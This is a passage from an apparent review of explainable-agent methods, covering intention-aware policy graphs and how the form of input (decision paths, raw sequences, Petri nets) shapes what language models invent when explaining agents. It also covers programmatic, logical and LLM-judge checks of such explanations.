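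Checkers has neither problem, because the player is a program and its moves are well defined. Qian and colleagues could have tested GPT-5's claim that one of Red's moves was a "necessary precursor" to scoring by returning to that position, making Red play something else and letting the game continue. If Red still scored in some continuations, the move wasn't necessary. Rerunning the player would also reveal the moves it rejected, which are missing from the log.

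### Intentions as probabilities

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) try to infer an agent's purposes from its recorded behaviour, without access to its program, its rewards or a simulator. The records must include the situation as well as the action. An analyst writes simple descriptions, such as "holding soup" or "the pot is empty", that group the situations into a manageable number of states. The policy graph has a node for each state. Counts from the records give the probability *P*(*s*′, *a* | *s*) that an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and ends up in state *s*′.

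The analyst then guesses what the agent may want. A desire *d* consists of a set of states, *S*_d, and an action, *a*_d, that fulfils the desire in any of them. The agent's intention in state *s* is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

*I*_d(*s*) = Σ *P*(path) · *P*(*a*_d | last state of the path).

The sum covers every path from *s* to a state in *S*_d that doesn't fulfil the desire on the way.

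Suppose an analyst suspects that the parcel robot wants to wait. The states record whether the robot has the key and whether it has already waited. At the start, the robot waits in two runs out of ten. In the other eight it fetches the key first, and in two of those it then waits. Its intention to wait is therefore 2/10 + 8/10 × 2/8 = 0.4 at the start, and 2/8 = 0.25 once it has the key.

Saying that the robot intends to wait when the probabilities are this low could mislead people, so the analyst sets a commitment threshold *C* and attributes only intentions whose probability reaches it. With *C* = 0.5, the analyst never attributes an intention to wait, so the waits that do happen go unexplained. With *C* = 0.3, the analyst attributes that intention at the start of every run, but in six runs out of ten the robot doesn't wait.

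Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. Interpretability is the share of time the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an attributed intention. Lowering the threshold raises interpretability and usually lowers reliability.

They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup, using 1,500 recorded episodes per graph. They proposed three kinds of desire: starting a soup, adding onions to it and serving it. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another kitchen, it attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in serving only about 15% of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle. The method also identified an agent that had never learned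 to play. The pair scored over 100 points on average, but this agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires, and its partner did all the work.

With a threshold of 0.5, every attributed intention has a probability of at least 0.5, so reliability can't fall below 50% for any agent. This makes a reliability of 91% less impressive. Even an agent that pressed buttons at random appeared reliable, because the method gave it intentions in states where random presses would probably fulfil a desire eventually. The agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states. Its low interpretability score revealed the problem, so the two measures need to be read together.

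The program can also use the graph to explain why the agent took a particular action, by calculating how much that action raises the probability of fulfilling a desire. In one state, an agent's intention to serve soup was 0.82, and the program's explanation for pressing "interact" was that it had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The program could also list the steps that should follow, ending with the soup on the serving counter.

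Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that policy graphs cannot properly explain why an agent didn't do something else, because counterfactuals require more than statistics. An analyst can compare how the chosen action and the alternative affect the intention, but has little or no data for this if the agent rarely or never took the alternative.

### Whose purpose is it?

A high probability that an agent will do something doesn't show that the agent is trying to do it. The parcel robot opened the door in all ten runs, so the method gives its intention to open the door a value of 1 from the start. The robot also used some of its battery in every run. The method would give an intention to run down the battery the same value if an analyst proposed it as a desire, and only the analyst's judgement keeps such side effects off the list of desires.

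Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept much of this. They treat desires as hypotheses and call proposing them anthropomorphism by a human observer. They concede that the attribution may not be strictly correct, but say that it is practical and that people constantly explain one another this way. A person who works beside the parcel robot mainly needs to know that it is about to go through the door. Attributing a purpose to the robot is useful if it helps the person predict this, even if nothing inside the robot corresponds to that purpose.

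This defence depends on how well the graph predicts the agent, and the intention scores can't show that because they are calculated from the graph's own probabilities. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a more independent check, in which a program plays the game by choosing actions according to the graph's probabilities. If the program scores much worse than the original agent, the graph has missed something important.

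In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. When a program based on the simplest graph replaced the agent, the average fell by 108 points, so the pair apparently served nothing. The loss disappeared when the graph's states also included the partner's position. Yet the intention scores hardly differed between the graphs, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues remark. A graph can therefore seem reliable for assigning purposes to an agent even if it leaves out information the agent needs to play.

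Predictions are also most likely to fail in situations that the records don't cover. In one run, the same agent stood beside the serving counter holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. In the recorded games, there had never been an onion there while the agent held soup. An agent that wanted to serve soup would have served it, but this one kept trying to pick up the onion and turning back and forth. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep that counter clear because its partner needed the space to pass it plates. When the counter was already clear, an agent with that habit would have behaved the same way as one that wanted to serve soup.

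## How does the form of the input change what the language model makes up?

Two agents can make the same move for different reasons, for example one to keep a counter clear and the other to serve soup. A language model asked to explain the move will usually give one reason anyway. That reason depends partly on the model's input, which may be a few conditions from a decision tree, a long recording, a Petri net or only the current situation. Each of these inputs leaves something unspecified, and language models tend to fill it in with whatever is usual in such cases.

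### One rescue team, three inputs

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, compared three inputs for the same agents. The agents are a medic and an engineer who move through a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. The engineer can clear rubble, which may hide a victim, and the medic can rescue victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they knew the right explanation for every move:

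- Under the Search policy, the agents explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone.
- Under the Rescue policy, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them.
- Under the Fixed policy, they follow a set route and ignore everything else.

The first input is a path through a decision tree. Zhang and colleagues train this tree to imitate the agent, as Madumal and colleagues did. A tree trained only on the agent's own runs eventually makes a mistake and reaches a situation the agent never encountered, where it has no example to follow. The DAgger algorithm corrects this by letting the tree act too. It records the situations the tree reaches, adds what the agent would do in each to the training data, and retrains the tree. This requires a working agent, because a log of old runs doesn't show what the agent would do in new situations.

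The finished trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue game, but only 78% in a version of Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, a game about finding an object in a grid. The program gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, so the results for this input leave out the steps that the tree gets wrong.

To explain an action, the program follows the tree from root to leaf and turns each condition into a sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". One example in the paper has 32 of these sentences. The sentences show which features the tree checked, which can reveal the strategy. If the path for an engineer's move contains only conditions about which rooms the team has explored, the engineer is probably searching, even if rubble is visible.

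The second input is a sample of raw behaviour, a sequence of situations with the action the agent took in each. The only behaviour in the third is the present step. The language model also receives the rules of the game and three worked examples with each input.

### A move that fits two strategies

Some situations are ambiguous because a searching agent and a rescuing agent would make the same move and differ only on the next one. In one example, the engineer leaves room (1, 0) and heads east, which fits both policies. Zhang and colleagues compared these situations with ones where the agent was still some way from its goal and ones where it was about to reach it. A human expert graded GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each combination. The table gives the percentage that identified the right strategy.

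| Policy | Situation | Decision path | Raw sequences | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | goal some way off | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search | goal one step away | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Search | ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue | goal some way off | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue | goal one step away | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Rescue | ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Fixed | all | 80 | 5 | 0 |

In ambiguous situations under the Search policy, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the decision path and in none with the raw sequences. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the raw sequences, it assumed the agent was rescuing. That is a sensible guess about a medic in a disaster zone, and it also explains the good results for the Rescue policy, where the guess was correct. GPT-4 got 70% of the ambiguous Rescue cases right even with no recorded behaviour.

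An evaluation that used only the Rescue policy would have made GPT-4 look fairly good at interpreting behaviour. To find out whether an explainer uses its input, researchers need to test it on agents that behave unexpectedly. M2-PALE's checkers player was trying to win, so a language model given no information about its games could still have described it as setting up captures and often been right.

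When the agent followed the Fixed policy, GPT-4 used raw sequences to predict its next move correctly in 65% of cases but never gave the right reason for it. The agent went up and down the grid, and GPT-4 picked up this pattern but missed that the agent was ignoring the victims.

### What the decision path leaves open

The path revealed the agent's strategy much better than it revealed the destination. When a searching agent was some way from its goal, GPT-4 named the right room in only 25% of cases. The 32-sentence example shows why this is hard. It mentions rubble in two rooms, and the worked explanation gives the nearer one, which is a reasonable guess.

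When a searching agent was one step from its goal, the path scored 70%, compared with 95% for the raw sequences and 90% for the input with neither. This is a second exception in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that the path gave more accurate explanations everywhere except for distant goals under Rescue. The path probably did worse here because it includes only the features that the tree checked, while the other two inputs include the whole current situation.

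For the same reason, the path can be a poor basis for predicting the next action. When the agent was about to complete its goal under the Rescue policy, GPT-4 correctly predicted what it would do afterwards in only 8 of 20 cases with the path, compared with 15 with raw sequences and 13 with neither. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path covers only the present decision, so it contains little about what the agent will do after completing that goal. Under the Search policy, however, GPT-4 predicted correctly in 80% of cases with the path. A searching agent's next goal is usually another unexplored room, and the path probably already lists some of those.

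The form of the input matters for distal explanations. A decision path is a good source for why the agent is clearing this rubble now, but a poor one for what it will do with the cleared room. A process model is more useful for explaining what comes next, because it contains the order of the steps but usually not the conditions for taking them.

### How much of the difference is due to the path?

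The three inputs differed in form as well as content. The path consisted of English sentences, while the raw sequences described each room with five digits, each a one or a zero, for exploration, victims, rubble, the engineer and the medic. Zhang and colleagues chose this format to save space, because one situation takes about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in English and about 440 in digits. GPT-4 may therefore have missed the strategy partly because it struggled to read the digits.

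The instructions also differed. In the rescue game, the prompt for the path warns that the agent "may not always be making optimal decisions", which could have discouraged GPT-4 from assuming that the agent followed the most sensible strategy. The printed prompts for the other two inputs lack this warning.

One of the worked examples in the prompt may even have taught GPT-4 the wrong assumption. In the example for the raw sequences, three rooms are still unexplored, and the engineer moves closer to both one of them and some rubble. The explanation, written by a human expert who didn't know the policy, concludes that the engineer is "likely following a strategy of moving towards the closest rubble". But the paper labels the example as the Search policy, under which the engineer would leave the rubble until later. If the label is right, the expert made the same mistake as GPT-4.

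The gap between 90% and 0% is far too large to be chance, even with 20 cases, but we can't attribute all of it to the decision path. A fairer test would present the raw sequences as sentences and use the same warning and correct examples for every input. The path would probably still have an advantage, because the tree was built by comparing many situations to find which features separate one action from another. With raw sequences, the language model has to make that comparison from a small sample.

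Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated least when given the path, but it sometimes hallucinated more when given raw sequences than when given no behaviour at all. They suggest that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had little information, making fewer false statements but also giving correct explanations less often. Another possible reason is that a long list of numbers gives the model more to misread. The number of hallucinations did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action, so a false detail about a distant room often did not harm the prediction.

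In a larger automated comparison, GPT-4o ranked the explanations by how well they agreed with a correct one. It covered the rescue game, Pac-Man and BabyAI, with explanations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. The path came first in most comparisons, though not all. In Pac-Man, GPT-4's explanations ranked highest for correctness when it received no behaviour. The usual strategy in Pac-Man is to eat food and avoid ghosts, so a default assumption is less likely to mislead there. (People also predicted the rescue agents' next moves better with explanations based on the path.)

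All four of these language models date from 2023 or earlier and are several generations old. Their exact percentages are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at reading long lists of numbers. The tendency to fall back on the usual case has lasted longer than the difficulty with such lists.

### Reading a process backwards

Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested ten language models, most of them from 2025, on business processes that ran in an unusual order. Each language model received a description of a process and had to build a process model from it, the reverse of explaining a process model.

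The researchers took four ordinary processes, such as handling a sales order, and made two altered versions of each. In one they reversed the steps, so that the company confirms the order first and receives the customer's enquiry last. In the other they shuffled the names of the steps. Each version came as both a written description and a condensed event log. A program measured whether the language model's output was closer to the version in the input or to the ordinary process.

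Across the ten language models, four processes and two altered versions, there were 80 chances to fall back on the ordinary process for each type of input:

| Input | Standard prompt | Prompt to use only the input |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 | 13 |
| Event log | 20 | 10 |

For example, when Kimi K2 was given the reversed log of the sales process, it produced a process model of the ordinary process instead of the one recorded in the log. Its model scored 1.00 for similarity to the ordinary process and 0.11 for similarity to the reversed one.

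Event logs led to fewer of these errors than written descriptions, probably because a list of steps leaves less room for interpretation. An instruction to rely only on the input halved the errors for both. M2-PALE gives the same kind of instruction, that every insight must be derivable from the net, but the finished text still has to be checked, even with a more capable language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average similarity score for ordinary written descriptions, at 0.80, but scored only 0.33 for reversed ones and 0.11 for shuffled ones.

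The names of the steps influence the language model's output through associations with typical processes. A step called "send order confirmation", unlike one called "t7", has a usual place in a sales process. But without the names, the explanation would not be useful, because a statement such as "t7 enables t9" doesn't tell readers what the steps do.

### Hiding the name of the game

The same question arises for famous test problems such as Lunar Lander, in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags without tipping it over. Language models have probably been trained on thousands of pages about it. If a language model attributes a crash to excessive speed, that explanation may come from the data or from training text that describes landers often crashing that way.

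In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried to separate explaining from remembering by disguising the game Lunar Lander. They collected 44 crashes and gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 the last part of each flight as a list of positions, speeds, angles, actions and rewards. In the disguised version, they removed every mention of the game and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the spacecraft. GPT-5 then scored the explanations, including its own, on six qualities.

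Without the game's name, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on correctness but higher on conciseness and helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six measures. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on what they had learned about the game in training, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the flight data. They add that the differences were modest and that the disguise may not have hidden the game completely. The game is fairly easy to recognise from a list of falling heights and engine firings.

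Correctness could drop even if the original explanations were based on the data, because knowledge of the game can help a language model read that data, for instance by letting it recognize a reward of −100 as a crash. GPT-5 may have used such knowledge when it correctly interpreted the seven points in M2-PALE. Prior knowledge does harm when the model uses it in place of the data. To detect this, researchers need cases in which the two conflict. Reversing a list of numbers makes the data harder to read, but the lander still crashes in the usual ways. A stricter test would change the game itself, for example by rewarding the lander for tipping over.

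The study also compared short prompts with longer ones that included the game's official documentation. The short prompts scored better on every measure, mostly because they led to shorter answers that followed the instructions more closely. Correctness changed little overall, and for Llama 3.2, the smallest of the three models, it improved with the documentation.

Background information can still help. Zhang and colleagues had to state in the prompt that rubble doesn't block movement in their game and that higher numbers lie further south, because GPT-4 would otherwise have treated rubble as an obstacle and higher numbers as further north. The documentation of a famous game probably repeats much of what a large language model learned in training, so it is more useful to list what is unusual about the agent's world.

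### From ten events to a hundred thousand

Van Oerle and colleagues tested how much behaviour a process model needs to contain. They took five simulated logs of 244,000 to 346,000 events each from a job shop, a workshop where each job passes through several machines. From each log they built Petri nets with the Inductive Miner, using the first 10 events, then the first 20, and so on up to 100,000, and finally the full log. Llama 3.3 explained each net, named bottlenecks and suggested improvements. A second copy of Llama 3.3 then rated each explanation from 1 to 10 against the net built from the full log.

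| Events used | Average rating, lowest to highest log |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6–5.0 |
| 20 | 5.4–6.1 |
| 100 | 5.0–6.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.4–7.2 |
| 10,000 | 6.8–7.2 |
| 100,000 | 7.8–8.0 |
| full log | 7.9–8.1 |

The average rose from just under 5 to about 8. Using the full log instead of 100,000 events made almost no difference. Van Oerle and colleagues conclude that a smaller log can be good enough when computing time is limited.

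The ratings don't measure how much the language model made up. An explanation that matches the ten-event net perfectly would still get a low rating, because that net lacks most of the process. A language model could get a higher rating by guessing the missing steps from general knowledge of workshops. An average job in these logs has about 242 events, so the first 100 events can't contain a complete average job, yet the explanations received ratings of 5.0 to 6.9. Perhaps the same few activities recur throughout a job, so that 100 events cover most of them, but the language model may also have filled in the rest, or the rater may have been generous.

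Asking the language model for bottlenecks encourages it to make things up whatever the size of the log, because these nets, like M2-PALE's, contain no times. The explanations still named bottlenecks, including steps with supposedly long waits. This may even have raised their ratings, since low-scoring explanations tended to give vague advice such as "investigating causes", while high-scoring ones proposed concrete changes. An explanation that said the net contains no times would probably have lost points.

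### One wait, four inputs

The parcel robot shows how these inputs differ. Suppose again that it waits whenever somebody is standing in the corridor, and that a user asks why it waited:

| Input | What the input supports | What the language model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | The tree checks whether the corridor is occupied before it chooses to wait | Why this matters, and what the robot will do next |
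| Situations and actions from many runs | The robot waited whenever the corridor was occupied | Nothing about this pattern, provided it finds it among all the other details |
| Current situation only | Somebody is in the corridor and the robot is waiting | Whether the two are connected |
| Petri net | The wait is optional and always comes before the door | That there was anybody in the corridor at all |

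The Petri net doesn't include any reason for the wait, so the language model has to make one up, and it would probably give the same explanation if the robot had been waiting for its battery to cool.

An analyst can reduce the guesswork by adding the relevant conditions from a decision path to each step of the Petri net, which would give the language model both the order of the steps and the circumstances of each. No experiment described here has tested this combination, or given one language model both a Petri net and a decision path for the same agent.

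### Compressing a whole policy

Explaining a general strategy requires more behaviour than explaining one move, and a raw recording may be too long to use. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, gave a language model 548 recordings of agents built on language models. It failed to explain 99 of them even after 20 attempts each, in some cases because the recording exceeded the limit on input length. It never failed when given a structured, checked report of each recording instead.

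SySLLM, the system in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), condenses an agent's behaviour into prose in several stages. It first runs the agent, usually for 50 episodes. A program called a captioner describes each situation and action in words, such as "the agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward". The language model GPT-4 Turbo then uses the captions and rewards to summarise the agent's goals, habits and weaknesses. If the captions don't fit into one prompt, the model summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries.

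Because the result varies from one attempt to the next, the system writes several candidate summaries *T*₁, …, *T*_K and picks one. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, φ(*T*ᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program averages these lists to find the centre *c* and calculates how far each summary lies from it:

*d*ᵢ = ‖φ(*T*ᵢ) − *c*‖.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) ranks its candidate summaries by their distance from the centre and chooses the one in the middle of the ranking. The first version used ten candidates and took the fifth closest. The paper reports that summaries near the centre tend to be general, while those further away contain more details about particular situations, so the middle one is a compromise. This procedure filters out a claim that appears in only one odd summary, but it can't remove an assumption that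 all ten share.

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues had graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own. The original summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average. The students accepted 84% of the points in the original summaries, with partial agreement counted as half. These figures cover eight of the nine agents.

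All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captioner may have caused this error. It describes what is in view at each step, so the text can mention a wall repeatedly whether or not the agent is checking for it. A language model given dozens of captions about walls could easily infer that the agent checks for them often.

The agents that chose their actions at random are the hardest test of default assumptions, because they have no strategy to find. In a simple door-unlocking game, the summary correctly described such an agent as unstructured. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the summary was much longer, criticised the random agent for "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures", and listed "predictable behavior" among its traits. "Predictable" may fit the agent's poor results, but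 it is wrong for actions chosen at random. The experts nevertheless accepted 93% of the points in this summary, a higher share than for any other agent. They had seen only the video, in which an agent that acts at random can look much like one that plans badly.

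## How can the text be checked against the model?

The experts who accepted nearly all of the summary of a random agent had only a video and their own impression to go by. Somebody who has the log and the process model can be stricter, by taking the text one sentence at a time and working out what in the record would make that sentence false. Suppose a language model has written four sentences about the parcel robot:

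| Sentence | Log | Directly-follows graph | Petri net |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always takes the key before it opens the door | True | False | True |
| It usually goes straight from the key to the door | True, in 8 of 10 runs | True, from the counts | Can't tell |
| It waits for the door to unlock | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Without the key, it would have waited | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

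The first sentence is true of the log but false of the graph, which also allows a run without the key (wait, door, parcel). A checker therefore has to specify which source it is comparing the text with.

Checking the second sentence requires counts, which a plain Petri net lacks, so readers should be suspicious of "usually" in an explanation of such a net. The third can't be tested because nobody recorded the state of the lock. The fourth is about a situation that never arose, since the robot took the key in all ten runs. To test it, somebody would have to hide the key and watch what the robot does.

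### Checking claims with a program

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, automated this kind of check for a game of hidden roles. Six AI players walk around a map of ten rooms, one of them is secretly an impostor, and in meetings they argue about who it is. The language model GPT-5.5 breaks each contribution to the discussion into separate claims, such as "I was in this room" or "I saw that player there". Ordinary code then compares each claim with the game's log and returns one of five verdicts:

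- true
- false
- wrong room, for the right activity in the wrong place
- near miss, for a claim like "I was there the whole time" that held only briefly
- unverifiable, if nothing in the log settles the claim

The sentence "it waits for the door to unlock" should get the last verdict. A checker that could only return true or false would have to either reject the sentence without evidence or accept it.

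A person checked 200 of these claims and found that 199 had been correctly extracted and judged. In a second test, GPT-5.5 recovered 220 of the 223 claims that a person had listed in 20 contributions. But on one set of games, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 71.6 claims per game, 19% more than the 60.4 that GPT-5.5 extracted. Since GPT-5.5 missed only about 1% of the claims in the second test, the two models probably divide sentences differently. A figure such as "14% of the claims are false" therefore depends partly on how finely the extractor divides the text.

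Yuan and colleagues also distinguish whether an accusation is correct from what it is based on, since a player may name the impostor without having seen anything. They found that 11.5% of ordinary players' accusations were based neither on something the accuser had observed nor on an earlier accusation in the same meeting. Explanations of agents need the same distinction, because a language model that correctly guesses why an agent waited may guess wrong the next time.

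### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills in, such as "The robot went straight from [step] to [step] in [number] of [number] runs." If the code that fills the gaps is correct, every sentence it produces agrees with the data, so nobody has to check them one by one. Saulières describes a system by Wang and colleagues that fills its templates from a planner's decision model. The system can justify an action by its expected reward or give the probability of each outcome.

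Templates can't add content, but their designers can make the fixed wording too strong. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* gives an example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five pieces in a row. The game-playing agent had 221 possible moves and chose one with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning. Its template text calls the position balanced, yet describes 89 of the moves as a "highly likely win". One of the moves the agent did not choose had an estimated 100% chance of winning, 45.09 points higher than the chosen move.

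These figures are probably due to chance in a small sample. The agent spent 1,111 of its 4,671 rounds of search on the chosen move, which left an average of about 16 for each of the others. A move simulated only two or three times scores 100% if it wins each time. The number in the text matches the one in the tree, but "highly likely win" is the designer's interpretation of it.

The text then explains why the agent didn't choose the 100% move. That move had a slightly worse score on a second measure, which averages a move's results wherever it occurs later in the simulations, and the text says this "influenced the result". The data printed beside the text include both scores but don't show whether the second one affected the choice. Somebody would have to run the search again without the second measure and see whether the choice changed. Templates reduce the work of checking, since a designer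 can examine each fixed phrase once, but a claim that a score influenced the choice still needs evidence that it did.

### Asking the search tree a question in logic

Many questions require a calculation over the whole search tree rather than a number that already exists. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this calculation before it writes any text. Its users are dispatchers who assign passengers to vehicles with the help of a tree search. A dispatcher picks a question template and fills it in, and the system translates the question into a logical formula. A checker then evaluates the formula on the tree, and a second template turns the result into sentences.

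Computation tree logic is a language for statements about branching futures. Each of its operators combines two letters. The first is A for "in all futures" or E for "in at least one future", and the second is G for "always" or F for "at some point". So AG(*p*) means that *p* holds at every point of every future, and EF(*p*) means that some future reaches a point where *p* holds.

The same method works on a process model. "The robot never goes through the door without the key" becomes

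AG(door open → key in hand).

A checker that tracks whether the robot has taken the key can prove or disprove, for a given model, that the robot always takes the key before the door. It will find this claim true of the parcel robot's Petri net and false of the directly-follows graph, where it can produce the path "wait, then door" as a counterexample.

That proof doesn't cover the translation into logic, and the paper includes an example of how the translation can go wrong. It gives two formulas for whether a passenger will be dropped off too late. AG(*t*_est > *t*_allowed) means that the passenger is late in every future, and AG(*t*_est ≤ *t*_d + *t*_allowed), where *t*_d is the requested drop-off time, means that the passenger is on time in every future. These aren't opposites. In the paper's sample answer, the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10% of cases, so both formulas are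 false if "late" means missing that time. A program that reported "not late" because the first formula was false would reassure the dispatcher, while one that reported "late" because the second was false would alarm them. An and colleagues avoid the problem by also calculating how often the delay occurs and how long it lasts, here between 19 and 27 minutes.

### Putting a language model around the logic

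Dispatchers don't always want to ask one of the prepared questions. In a later system, An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, let them type whatever they like. A language model assigns each question about a particular decision to one of 26 types, and writes the corresponding variables and logic by following examples for that type. The program then collects one of three kinds of evidence:

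| Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Base-level | A single node of the tree |
| Derived | A calculation over several nodes, such as an average |
| Logic comparison | Two branches, compared using computation tree logic |

For general questions, such as how the search works, the evidence comes from a small collection of background texts instead. Finally, a language model writes the answer from the question and the evidence. It no longer has to calculate any numbers, but it can still misreport them.

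The team prepared 620 questions with hand-written reference answers and asked each one three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, a program developed to test whether a summary is consistent with its source text, and with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The table gives the scores for the first attempt.

| | FactCC, model alone | FactCC, with logic | BERTScore, model alone | BERTScore, with logic |
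|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 42% | 72% | 40% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26% | 68% | 6% | 87% |

All eight unrounded percentages are multiples of 1/520, and only the 40% is also a multiple of 1/620. The results therefore probably cover 520 questions, 20 for each of the 26 types, and leave out 100 questions about background knowledge. The two rows also aren't quite comparable, because the paper names GPT-4o as the model working alone but GPT-4 as the model inside the framework.

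The improvement is large enough that such details are unlikely to account for it. The Llama model improves most, and with the logic it scores nearly as well as GPT, as one would expect if the program had taken over the difficult part. It is less clear what the scores measure. Both compare the answer with a paragraph that a person wrote, so a mistake in that paragraph would count against a correct answer. FactCC was also made for summaries, not for explanations full of probabilities and delays, so it may fail a correct answer or pass one that contains a wrong number. Looking up each number in the evidence would be simpler and more reliable.

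### Reading the tree without logic

Lu and colleagues give the language model the relevant statistics from the tree instead of using the formulas. A separate component decides whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer the question, and it decided correctly for all 21 test questions. If there isn't enough evidence, the agent runs more simulations from the point in question.

These extra simulations can show what would probably have happened after another move, but not why the agent rejected that move, since it chose without them. If the agent simulated going up only twice before it went left, the true answer to "why not up?" is that those two simulations looked bad, even if 500 later ones look good.

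To evaluate the finished explanations, the researchers checked whether each one mentioned the key evidence:

| The explanation mentions | Passed |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision | 16 of 21 |
| The risk | 19 of 21 |
| The situation and action in the question | 19 of 19 |
| Everything required | 15 of 21 |

(The text of the paper has slightly different counts, such as 15 for the agent's decision.)

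This kind of check finds omissions but not errors. The answer that gave the risk of going down on the ice as both 34.1% and 78.4% still has the right keywords because it mentions the agent's decision and a risk.

A short program could do better by extracting each number with the action and quantity it describes and looking it up in the tree. It would find two values for one quantity. It could also confirm that a total value of −265.91 over 363 visits gives the stated average of −0.733. The claim that left had the highest average "among all possible actions" would be harder to check. The answer gives figures for left, down and right but not up, so a reader can't verify it from the text.

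### A pointer for every statement

Vineis and colleagues make such checks easier by attaching references to the explanation's source material before the explanation is written. Their system explains agents that answer questions with tools such as web search. It breaks the user's request into small requirements. For each step, a language model proposes updates on whether the agent now behaves as if it had met a requirement, which the model infers from the agent's next action, and on whether the recording contains evidence that the agent has met it. Each proposal must cite a specific place in the recording, and ordinary code discards proposals that cite a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry.

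The code can label each requirement by comparing the agent's behaviour with the recorded evidence. It labels a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent proceeds as though it were settled but the recording contains no evidence for it, and "missed" if the evidence was there but the agent kept searching. A language model then writes the explanation, with instructions to refer only to the resulting report.

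To test the reports, people read 32 recordings and filled in the same form by hand. With any discrepancy counted as an error, the system's reports recovered 82% of the entries on average. A language model that filled in the same form in one go, without the checks, recovered 6%, so the gain comes from the procedure rather than the form.

A valid pointer shows only that the cited place exists. The system can optionally test whether the cited text supports the statement, but even in the checked reports, nearly a fifth of the entries were wrong or missing. For process models, the pointers could be simpler. Each sentence would cite an arrow, a transition or a set of runs, and a reader could click through to it. In M2-PALE, GPT-5 quoted a transition for its "necessary precursor", and a reader can find the error by checking the quotation against the net.

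### Asking another language model

Looking things up works for numbers and steps, but explanations also contain looser statements, such as "this stabilises the lander". Researchers often have a second language model grade these. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, by Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), tests how good such judges are. Experts graded 198 explanations of an agent that lands a spacecraft. Three language models graded the same explanations, and their majority vote decided. The results for soundness, which means being logically correct about the game and the agent's goal, were:

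| Experts' verdict | Explanations | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 148 | 125 |
| Partly sound | 12 | 1 |
| Unsound | 38 | 25 |

The judges agreed with the experts in 76% of cases. A judge that called every explanation sound would have reached 75%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for such lopsided data and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which doesn't match its own table.)

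Belouadah and colleagues then planted typical mistakes in correct explanations and repeated the test. The judges caught 76 of 95 unsound explanations (80%), up from 66%. The researchers took this as a sign that judges are more reliable on a balanced set of examples, but the share of bad explanations that a judge catches doesn't depend on how many good ones are in the set. If the verdicts on the 38 original unsound explanations stayed the same, the judges caught about 51 of the 57 with planted mistakes. Planted mistakes are probably easier to spot than those language models make, so a judge that passes a test with planted mistakes may do worse in practice.

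Many of the judges' errors on partly sound explanations followed two patterns. The judges took wording too literally, and treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". They also gave full marks to fluent explanations that got a few effects right and were vague about the rest. The wording errors largely disappeared when the judge and the writer came from the same family of models, but a related judge might also share the writer's assumptions. This risk applies to the study by Van Oerle and colleagues, which used Llama 3.3 both to write the explanations and to rate them.

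The judge in Vineis and colleagues' study was even more lenient. It rated 19 of 23 explanations that a language model had written directly from the recordings as satisfactory, while people rated only five as satisfactory. The judge was much better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the checked report, flagging 14 of 16 that people had found unfaithful to the recording.

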